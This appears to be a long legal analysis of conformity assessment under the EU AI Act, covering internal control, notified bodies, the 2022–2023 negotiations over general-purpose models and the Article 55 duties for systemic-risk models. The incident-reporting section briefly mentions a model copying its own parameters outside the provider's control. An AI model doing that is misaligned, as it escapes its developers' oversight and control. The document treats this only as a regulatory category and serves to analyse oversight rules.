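3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the program, and its plans for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

Annex VI requires no other steps. The firm doesn't have to use reviewers who had no part in building the program, run any particular test, or send its findings to an authority for approval.

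Suppose the firm discovers that its program ranks women slightly below men with similar experience because it learned from past hiring decisions. The Act requires the firm to look for such bias and take appropriate measures against it. But the Act sets no threshold for an acceptable gap, and until there is a harmonised standard, the firm has to decide when it has done enough. It then signs the declaration of conformity, registers the program and begins to sell it.

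The Commission discussed a very similar case in its impact assessment. It conceded that some recruitment software might be profitable only if the provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women, and concluded that the right to equal treatment should come before the sale. Under internal control, however, the provider that could lose the sale also decides whether it has dealt with the discrimination.

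An authority may still examine the program later. It can demand the documentation and the training data, order the firm to correct or withdraw the program, and impose fines. These powers should discourage outright false declarations. However, the Commission observed in 2021 that people affected by such systems often don't know that AI was used, so they don't complain. The adopted Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use such a system.

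The Commission estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time employees to supervise the new law, depending on what it already had. It noted that data protection authorities had 20 to 60 employees in small countries and usually 150 to 250 in large ones. An authority with a handful of inspectors could examine only a few of the files that providers write under Annex VI. This is a serious weakness because the system was designed to rely on strict enforcement after sale.

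The firm also needs no new assessment for updates that it planned and documented in advance. The Commission took this approach partly from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had suggested something similar for medical software in 2019. The arrangement is practical, but an assessor has to judge how the program will behave after changes that nobody has made yet. Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex VI requires only a single assessment of the quality system and the monitoring plans, so nobody has to check later whether the firm keeps to them.

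### The notified body: a face-recognition system

Suppose another company wants to sell a stadium operator its software, which searches recorded camera footage for people on a watchlist. No full set of harmonised standards or common specifications covers the product, so the company must follow Annex VII and go to a notified body.

The company applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to any other. The body audits the company's quality management system against Article 17, the same article the hiring firm used to check itself. If the quality management system is adequate, the body approves it and gives its reasons.

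The body also examines the technical file for this product. If it needs the training, validation and testing data for its work, the company must give it full access, possibly through a remote connection. The body can demand further evidence or tests, for example if the company has reported error rates for men and women but not for different age groups. If the company's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

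Under the final Act, a notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), only on a reasoned request and after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking. The 2021 proposal let the body see the source code on a reasoned request alone. Inspecting the model is more useful, since a face-recognition system's behaviour depends mostly on what it has learned. But lawmakers made the model harder to access, and a company that wants to keep it secret can argue for a long time about whether other checks would be enough.

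If the product meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate. Article 44 limits the certificate to four years, or five for AI in regulated products, but the body can extend it after a new assessment. The Commission had proposed a five-year limit for all systems. If the product fails, the body refuses the certificate and explains why. If the training data caused the failure, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

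After the sale, the notified body audits the company periodically to check that it still follows its approved procedures. The body may enter the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and can run more tests on the certified system. The company must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the company fixes the problem in time.

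This procedure is far more demanding than the one in Annex VI, though Annex VII requires only periodic audits, not the unannounced visits that lawmakers introduced for medical devices after the PIP scandal. Data protection law, not the certificate, determines whether the stadium may scan its visitors' faces.

### Who can act as the notified body

Article 31 adapts the independence rules of product law to AI. A body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design the systems it assesses or advise on them. For example, an assessor could not help the face-recognition company improve its training data and then approve that data.

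The body also needs permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. If it hires outside experts, its own staff must be able to judge their work. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends that candidates obtain accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a standard for auditors of management systems would be too narrow, because Annex VII also covers the AI system's technical documentation.

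If the company offers its software to the police, the public authority that replaces the notified body is usually the data protection authority. For most EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. These authorities know privacy law better than most certifiers, and they don't risk losing a client. But the authority that certifies a police system also has to supervise it afterwards, and it may be slow to find fault with its own decision.

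The public authority assesses the system only when the provider follows Annex VII. Once harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the provider has applied them in full, it may choose internal control instead, even for a system it sells to the police.

### AI inside products

Jacobs and colleagues dispute that AI in regulated products is checked better than other high-risk AI, even though a notified body usually examines the product. They compared the procedures in the product laws with Annex VII and found that each standard module applies to at least some products. Module H1, which Annex VII resembles, is rare, though it applies to some products, including lifts and cableways.

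Several of the other modules, including B, C, F and G, involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. A notified body can examine a sample and approve it without asking how the manufacturer will respond if the product starts to behave differently. This is usually enough for a metal part, but an AI system that keeps learning can become less accurate or more biased after the inspection, and an opaque one can fail in ways that a few tests don't reveal. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessor has to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and has to do so more than once. The 2026 amendments added an audit of the quality system and later surveillance for AI in products, according to the European Commission's text of Article 43.

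The reliance on older laws also affects which AI counts as high-risk, since that depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers wrote most of those laws without AI in mind, so a manufacturer can add AI that makes a product more dangerous without the AI counting as high-risk. The German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband, whose members would gain from more compulsory certification, commented on this gap in 2021.

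Custom-made medical devices are the most worrying example in the article by Jacobs and colleagues. Diagnostic software made to order can belong to the highest risk class, because a wrong result could kill the patient. Yet unless the device is an implant, its manufacturer does not need an outside assessment. The AI in it is therefore exempt from both notified-body assessment and all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it faces fewer checks under the Act than the CV ranker. Lawmakers partly closed the gap for machinery by requiring outside assessment wherever self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. Most other product laws contain no such rule.

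Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in toys and some machines can be high-risk, even though the makers of these products can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Article 6 could be read to exclude such AI for that reason. But Article 43 sets an extra condition specifically for these makers, who must also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements, and this condition would be pointless if their AI were never high-risk.

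### Objections to internal control

In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this division and called for outside assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule. They acknowledged that data protection law contained no such requirement, but argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI and that outside assessment would give people more confidence in AI.

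The Commission had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. If the risks were new, assessing them was new too, and a certificate from an assessor who did not know what to look for would be worth little. Machinery manufacturers, who opposed compulsory certification under a separate law, argued in October 2021 that notified bodies varied considerably in competence and often struggled with new technologies such as AI. The manufacturers had an interest in saying so, but lawmakers gave a similar reason in recital 125.

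But the Commission required outside assessment for remote biometric identification because the threat to fundamental rights was particularly high. This weakens the argument from inexperience, because if certifiers were too inexperienced to judge risks to rights, it is hard to see why they should have started with the most serious ones. One could reply that biometrics should be treated differently because face recognition is easier to test than most AI, since an assessor can count how often a system matches the wrong person. That is a good reason, but the Commission gave a different one.

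Another objection is that once standards cover everything the Act requires of biometric systems, no system on the Annex III list will need outside assessment unless its provider chooses not to follow them. Standards bodies would also gain considerable influence over fundamental rights, and many of the people who write standards are engineers from industry. The Commission has some control, because it requests the standards and decides whether to cite them in the Official Journal, but a committee that decides how large a gap in error rates is tolerable is still making a political choice.

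Lawmakers added a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Commission had rejected as unnecessary in 2021. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private organisations must carry one out before they use certain high-risk systems. This adds a review by someone other than the provider, but it is still a form of self-assessment because deployers assess their own use of the system. A private company that uses the CV ranker to fill ordinary jobs generally doesn't have to do one.

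The Act addresses its critics' concerns mainly through Article 43(6), which lets the Commission extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas. The Commission could, for example, require an outside audit of a hiring firm's quality system without requiring a certificate for each product. Parliament or the Council can block such a decision.

Before extending third-party assessment to more systems, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Either could delay an extension. Notified bodies have little reason to hire people who can assess recruitment or credit-scoring systems while no provider in those fields needs a certificate, so the capacity may never develop. Evidence that internal control works badly would have to come mainly from reported incidents and inspections, and badly run providers are the least likely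 to notice or report their own failures. The Commission could give notified bodies time and a reason to prepare by announcing an extension several years in advance.

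## Why general-purpose models got separate rules, 2022 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft had no procedure for checking a general-purpose model, because it sorted AI by intended purpose. The firm that sold the CV ranker could declare an intended purpose, but the company that trained the language model inside it could not. Recital 60 of the draft, which EUR-Lex reproduces beside Parliament's amendments, lists pre-trained models, software tools and data among what outside suppliers provide. Under the draft, these suppliers should cooperate with the provider "as appropriate".

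This put the responsibility on the firm that knew less about the model. If the CV ranker marked women down because of something the language model had learned in training, the ranker's provider had to deal with the problem, even if that provider had never seen the training data. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* later made this a central argument for regulating model developers. It argued that some flaws arise while a company develops the model, and that small firms that build on it may be unable to fix them.

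The Council and Parliament each wrote rules to close the gap. They then merged them in trilogues, the closed meetings in which the two institutions and the Commission negotiate a final text. They disagreed sharply over which models to cover and how strictly to regulate them, but much less over who should assess them.

### The Council's text of December 2022

The Council of the EU's common position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added three articles on "general purpose AI systems". Member states' ambassadors agreed the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The text's definition of these systems included software for speech recognition, image recognition and translation, so the Council evidently had in mind a broader and less capable class of AI than the models that later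 dominated the debate.

Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would first have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adapt those requirements through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the member states' control. The Council explained in its covering note that this left time for a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, and that member states would have the final say.

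Under Article 4b(3), the provider would have assessed its own system through internal control, without having to verify its quality management system. The article made no exception for biometrics, so a company that sold a general-purpose system that could identify faces could have used internal control. A firm that turned that system into a face-identification product would have needed a notified body if there were no standards.

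Internal control requires a purpose to assess against, so the Council replaced "intended purpose" with the system's possible high-risk uses. Read literally, this would have required a language model's developer to assess it for recruitment, exam scoring, credit, asylum decisions and every other use on the high-risk list, without knowing which employers, schools or banks would use it or how. This would have been hard to do well, and a careless developer could have completed the paperwork without properly assessing the model.

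Article 4c also exempted providers from all these duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion didn't count if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Many developers would presumably have tried to use this exemption. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of an Act based on the risk of each use.

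### Parliament's text of June 2023

Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT became public. MEPs adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position covered "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Its Article 28b applied to all such models, including open-source ones.

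Before release, a provider had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to document any risks it couldn't remove. It also had to run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

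The provider had to assess the model's safety and performance by appropriate methods, "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". Because "such as" introduces an example, a provider could have complied by testing its model thoroughly with its own staff. Lawyers at the firm Sidley read the article this way, writing in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that providers "may seek to rely on" independent experts.

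Parliament gave its reason in recital 60h: expertise in assessing conformity was lacking, and methods for audits by third parties were not yet mature. The industry was developing its own methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and Parliament thought these partly served the purpose of an audit. It wanted developers to test their models extensively, for instance by involving independent evaluators, and it wanted the Commission and a new AI Office to review the arrangement periodically. Under recital 60g, the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems, so the rules on conformity assessment did not apply to them.

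The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research institute on data and AI, asked lawmakers to implement Article 28b in full and strengthen it. It also supported Parliament's plan to let the AI Office coordinate cases against developers, including on-site inspections.

### The tiered proposals of October 2023

In October the negotiators began to discuss stricter rules for the largest models only. The Commission suggested this orally at a trilogue on 2 and 3 October, according to reporting by the French outlet Contexte, relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and models with a significant impact would face further duties, such as "evaluation or third-party audits". Nobody had yet decided which models would count as having a significant impact.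 Gulf News reported that negotiators backed a preliminary plan of this kind, partly because it would spare start-ups.

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated on behalf of the member states, developed the idea for the trilogue of 24 October. One of the fullest accounts of its proposal comes from a critic, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by an industry association and three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha. It describes three tiers:

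- Developers of all foundation models would document them, evaluate them against benchmarks and record the results of internal red-teaming.
- "Very capable" models, defined by the computing power used to train them, would also undergo external red-teaming by "vetted red-testers".
- Additional rules would apply to general-purpose systems with many business or private users.

This was the closest the negotiators came to compulsory outside assessment of models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written for lawmakers the same month, objects to external testing both before and after release, which fits the Forum's account. Neither document mentions a certificate, so a company could apparently have released its model whatever the testers concluded.

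After the October trilogue a deal on tiers seemed within reach, and Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). In early November Spain proposed that only the Commission should enforce the model rules. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, refers to tests of high-impact models by "internal or qualified external red teams". The Commission could also have audited a model itself or sent in independent auditors, according to *EU’s AI Governance Framework Takes Shape*, a second-hand account of press reports. If these summaries are accurate, outside testing had become optional by 7 November, before the talks broke down.

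### The French, German and Italian paper

The talks broke down a few days later. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, said he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at best as he left the room.

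France, Germany and Italy then set out an alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate the applications of AI, not the technology, because the risks lie in the applications. They rejected both the two-tier approach and what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

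The plan required every developer to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works and what it can and cannot do. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. The developer would do all the testing. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check whether developers followed them, and other companies could report a developer that broke the code of conduct.

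Developers would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and didn't correct the problem, the EU could introduce sanctions after a further impact assessment. This text required less outside scrutiny than any of the others. Nobody other than the developer had to examine the model, and a developer that published a misleading card would have faced little more than bad publicity.

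The governments' best argument was that lawmakers could easily choose the wrong tests. Developers had not settled how to red-team a model or how much access to give testers, and a method written into law in 2023 might have become outdated before the law applied, whereas a code is easier to revise. This supports keeping technical detail out of the legislation, but it doesn't explain why the duty to test should carry no penalty.

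### From the compromise to the December agreement

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, according to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). The compromise replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", kept the tiers, and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks. Digital Watch reported in *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* that leading MEPs answered the three governments with their own proposal. Member states planned to meet again on 23 November to break the deadlock, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*.

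The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the Spanish presidency sent to the ambassadors on 28 November, merged the competing positions. The presidency described the text's obligations as "very limited". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it by standardised protocols and document the results. If the model posed systemic risks, the provider would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It could show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, or by persuading the Commission that it had another adequate method.

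This text no longer required red-teaming. Only the annex on technical documentation still mentioned it, where providers were to describe any "internal and/or external" adversarial testing if applicable. The presidency presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the final Act. A model also qualified if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Unlike the final Act, the text also gave a presumption of conformity to providers that followed an approved code.

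The last trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December. The negotiators settled the model rules within the first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, and spent much of the remaining time on other disputes. They announced a political agreement on the whole Act late on 8 December, though SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* dates the end of the talks to 9 December. Providers of systemic-risk models would have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the Commission, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency. These duties were binding, but The Next Web (2023) reported that industry, scientists, civil society and others would work out the details with the Commission in codes of practice.

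| Text | What it covered | Who would assess | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | The provider, by internal control | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | The provider | Independent experts, as one suitable method |
| Spanish presidency, October 2023 | All foundation models, with more duties for "very capable" ones | The provider and vetted red-testers | Compulsory for "very capable" models, as reported |
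| Spanish presidency, early November 2023 | High-impact models | Internal or external red teams, with possible Commission audits | Optional, as reported |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | All foundation models | The developer, through a model card | None, though a public body could check the cards |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | The provider | None required |
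| Agreement, December 2023 | As above, with adversarial testing added | The provider, which reports to the Commission | None required |

Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over that of the three governments. It did prevail on whether the duties should be binding. But Parliament and the governments had always largely agreed on who should assess the models, since both left that work to the developer. The adopted Act also lets a provider use its own staff for adversarial testing.

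### Reasons in the official texts

The Council chose internal control in 2022, and Parliament left the assessment to providers in June 2023. Both institutions therefore started from self-assessment before the lobbying and disputes of autumn 2023, so those events can't be its origin, though they can explain why compulsory outside red-teaming didn't survive.

One official reason for treating models differently was that they have no fixed purpose. Parliament wrote in its recitals that developers can reuse a foundation model in countless other systems, that nobody knew how such models would evolve, and that firms further down the chain have little control over them. This is a convincing case for separate rules, but it leaves open who should assess the models. An outsider can test whether a model gives useful help with making a chemical weapon without knowing who will use it, and the test doesn't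 have to lead to a certificate. ORCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, proposed tests of this kind, which would measure whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it tends to do so.

Parliament's statement that expertise was lacking is more directly relevant. Google made the same point and added that testers had no settled standards for which weaknesses to look for or how to disclose them responsibly. The lack of expertise and standards was a strong argument against certification in 2023, because assessors have to know what counts as a pass before they can issue a certificate. It is a weaker argument against compulsory testing without a certificate. Parliament recommended independent evaluators in the same recital, so it must have believed that some competent ones existed.

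The lack of standards is harder to assess. The three governments objected to untested norms, and Parliament wanted standards to accompany the new duties. The Commission's May 2023 request to the European standards bodies for AI standards covered only high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament. Lawmakers accepted the lack of standards as a reason to rely on model developers, although in EU product law, and in the AI Act's own rule for face recognition, missing standards are a reason to bring in an independent body.

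Lawmakers could defend this because researchers had not agreed on a way to test models that a certifier could have used in place of a standard. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, pointed to uncertainty about benchmarking methods and the difficulty of aligning systemic risk with high capability. The lack of standards explains quite well why lawmakers turned to codes of practice, but less well why only the developer must apply the code.

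Lawmakers also wanted a single supervisor. The Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that the new model rules "would require a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", and that placing the AI Office inside the Commission would make the best use of resources. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that national enforcement alone would not work, particularly for large platforms. IAPP noted that critics had questioned the efficiency of EU data protection law, under which one national authority takes the lead on each company's cross-border cases.

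A central supervisor suited a small number of companies that sell the same model in every member state, and it fitted poorly with notified bodies, which national authorities appoint and monitor. But the Commission could have supervised developers centrally and still required outside tests, as the Spanish proposals show. At most, centralisation made self-assessment easier to accept, because a regulator with access to the model could check the developer's work.

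### Mistral, lobbying and the deadline

The remaining explanations come mainly from negotiators, journalists and researchers. None of them appears in the official texts as a reason for dropping outside tests, but those texts would probably leave them out even if they were true.

The best documented reason is the fear of harming European companies. IAPP reported that France and Germany thought the proposed rules would hurt domestic developers such as Mistral, a French start-up. Italy, France and Germany also said openly that they wanted European companies to emerge in the global race. This fear explains why the talks broke down, and probably why the presidency then offered such limited obligations. It can't explain why the Council chose internal control in 2022, because Mistral was founded in 2023.

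The fear also seems exaggerated. Taylor Wessing observed that the stricter tier would mainly affect the leading developers, most of them from outside Europe. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a Stanford University research centre on foundation models, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid supported tiers because she thought they would let competitors emerge without onerous restrictions. European businesses didn't all share Mistral's interests either. An alliance of small and medium-sized firms wanted rules for foundation models, presumably because its members build on those models. The governments could reply that a start-up hopes to grow, and that its next model may reach a threshold its current one doesn't.

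Company lobbying is another plausible cause. Google asked lawmakers for a code of practice written with industry, and warned that compulsory external testing regardless of identified risk would be unworkable. The final text provided for the code and did not require outside testers. But Google also opposed thresholds based on computing power and wanted general-purpose AI regulated only in high-risk uses, and it lost on both points. Its preferences on testing also matched what Parliament had already written in June. Showing that lobbying changed the result would require evidence that particular negotiators changed their position because of it, not just a match between a company's wishes and the final text.

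Negotiators were short of time, with European elections due the following year, and Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". IAPP reported that his co-negotiator, Brando Benifei, suggested leaving some details out of the text for the AI Office to develop later. This helps to explain why so much ended up in codes of practice. But the deadline doesn't explain the choice of self-assessment, because lawmakers could have required outside audits of the most capable models in one sentence and left those details to the AI Office too.

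The lack of expertise best explains why nobody proposed certification. The resistance of the three governments probably best explains why the milder duty of outside red-teaming didn't return in December, but this is less certain because the Spanish presidency had apparently made outside testing optional before the governments blocked the talks.

### The case for binding outside audits

Five days before the last trilogue, Stanford CRFM proposed an audit duty that might have been workable. Developers of high-impact models would give independent auditors enough access to examine the models. The AI Office would decide which auditors were sufficiently qualified and independent, and how much access each audit required, after consulting the developer and the auditor. The researchers credited the idea to the Spanish position and presented the whole plan as a possible compromise, not as their ideal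 law.

This proposal answers several of the objections. The AI Office could have approved only the few competent auditors, and more might have entered the field once they had a guaranteed market. A developer could not have refused access by claiming that a superficial look was enough. But the proposal didn't say who would choose or pay the auditor, and the experience of Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that this matters a great deal.

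Stanford CRFM could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties for high-impact models, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of developing and running such a model. That is plausible for a company that spends tens of millions of euros on training, though developers may worry more about delay than about fees.

Supporters of outside audits also distrusted the developers' own accounts. Stanford CRFM argued that developers disclosed too little for anyone to hold them accountable, and that disclosure was getting worse. ORCG wanted the Act to require explicitly that independent auditors lead the evaluation of the most advanced models. Such a rule would cover companies that prefer to test alone. Careful companies may invite outside testers anyway, and Article 28b would have encouraged them to, but it mentioned outside testing only as an example and would not have required it.

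Google made the best case against requiring outside tests. It argued that external testers might see the confidential technology of several competing companies, and that a published list of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. It also argued that if the law required the same tests for every advanced model, companies would have to run them even where nobody had identified a risk. These problems are serious, but confidentiality rules and restricted reporting would reduce them, as they do for notified bodies that examine other companies' designs. Google also compared evaluating a model to crash-testing a car, which doesn't help its argument because a carmaker in the EU needs an authority's approval before selling a new type of car.

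Part of the industry accepted outside scrutiny. The European AI Forum complained about bureaucracy and rejected the computing threshold, but it proposed regular external red-teaming of closed models before release, by testers the AI Office had vetted. Afterwards, independent auditors would check compliance in a process organised by the Office. Developers that published their models and risk documentation would be exempt. The Forum had its own interest in this plan, which would have placed most of the burden on companies that keep their models secret. Still, developers such as Aleph Alpha had signed a statement asking for outside testing, which makes it hard to argue that such testing was impossible.

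Parliament's objection concerned the state of auditing in 2023, and lawmakers could have addressed it by requiring outside audits from a later date. They delayed many of the Act's other duties to give companies and authorities time to prepare. Neither Article 28b nor the presidency's text of 28 November set a later start date for outside audits.

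## What the 2024 Act requires of systemic-risk models

The 2024 Act kept to the bargain of December 2023, under which the provider of a systemic-risk model has binding duties but assesses its own work and answers to the European Commission. Articles 51 to 56 set out the duties, and Articles 88 to 94 and 101 set out the Commission's powers. Many of these provisions are only a sentence or two long, so much of the detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

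### Classification and notice

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will use more than 10^25 operations in training, which can happen before the model exists. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep checking its actual computing use.

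The estimate should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count evaluations or red-teaming, so thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold. It also doesn't have to count the training of a large model that it uses to teach a smaller one. This exclusion could leave a small but very capable model below the threshold, although the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model.

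A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission treats these as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. If the Commission has designated a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

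The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time, so the standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as models improve. The threshold of 10^25 operations changes only if the Commission adjusts it, which Article 51 requires when necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the figure was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments. If it stays there, the AI Office will have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier, or consider requests for exemption one at a time.

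Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A firm that adapts a language model to rank CVs will almost never reach that level.

### Documentation

Article 53 requires the provider of every general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* include the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. For systemic-risk models, the annex also requires the evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, a description of internal or external adversarial testing. A provider that used outside testers must therefore record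 this, but the annex doesn't require outside testing.

The provider must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. This partly fixes the weakness of the 2021 draft, which made the firm with the CV ranker responsible for a model it knew little about. The firm should now learn about the model's known limitations and the kind of data used to train it, though it has no right to see the data. The provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source developers can skip some of these documents unless their model poses systemic risk.

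A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model. In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, the representative's tasks include verifying that the provider has written the documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a second check on a systemic-risk model, but the check is weak because the provider chooses the representative and the definition doesn't prevent it from choosing its own European subsidiary.

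### The four duties of Article 55

A provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the provider must document the results. The Act doesn't list the tests, so where researchers have not yet agreed on a protocol, the provider in practice chooses its own.

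Under recital 114, providers can carry out the adversarial testing, as appropriate, through "internal or independent external testing", so outside testers are optional. Internal testing arguably isn't always appropriate, for example when a company lacks expertise in biological weapons, but the provider makes that judgment in the first instance. Recitals don't create duties, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission said its enforcement would take into account that external evaluators were still developing their methods and might at first be inconsistent.

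The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the development, release or use of the model. Evaluation can show whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but the provider must also consider how many people will have access, what tools the model can use and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. This work must continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run and includes every later update by the same provider. A high-risk system, by contrast, needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

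Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. If a provider finds that its safeguards stop 98% of attempts to obtain instructions for a nerve agent, the provider must be the first to decide whether that is enough.

The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the Commission applies the same definition to models. That definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission adds serious security breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters outside the provider's control.

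The remaining duty is to provide cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. Anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without the provider's safeguards. For open models, this protection matters mainly before release, when the provider has not yet published the parameters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* of 2024 said that providers of open models might need to assess and reduce the risks before release, because doing so afterwards is harder.

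These duties don't include getting a licence, so the provider can release the model before the AI Office reads its risk assessment.

### How a provider shows compliance

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for models. The provider can instead persuade the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. In 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code of Practice was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

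Unlike a standard, a code gives no presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that codes "have limited legal effect" and gives this as a reason to abolish the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

Following the Code is evidence of compliance, but the Commission may find it insufficient. If a provider ran every evaluation the Code calls for but missed an obvious danger, the Commission could conclude directly that the provider had not assessed its risks properly. If the provider had instead followed a standard that covered risk assessment, the Commission would first have to rebut the presumption that the provider had complied. The practical difference is probably smaller, because the Commission has declared the Code adequate and would look odd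 fining a company that had followed it carefully.

Signing also has practical advantages. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters.

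The Commission regards codes as temporary, but it had not asked for any standards on models by October 2026, so the Code may last for years. Common specifications would also give a presumption of conformity, but the Commission can't yet replace the Code with them. Under Article 41, it can adopt them only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and not received a satisfactory one.

### The Commission's powers on paper

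Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, and it acts through the AI Office. Its supervision could start with a provider's own notice or report, a complaint from a company that has built on the model, or an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The panel has to give reasons for an alert, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

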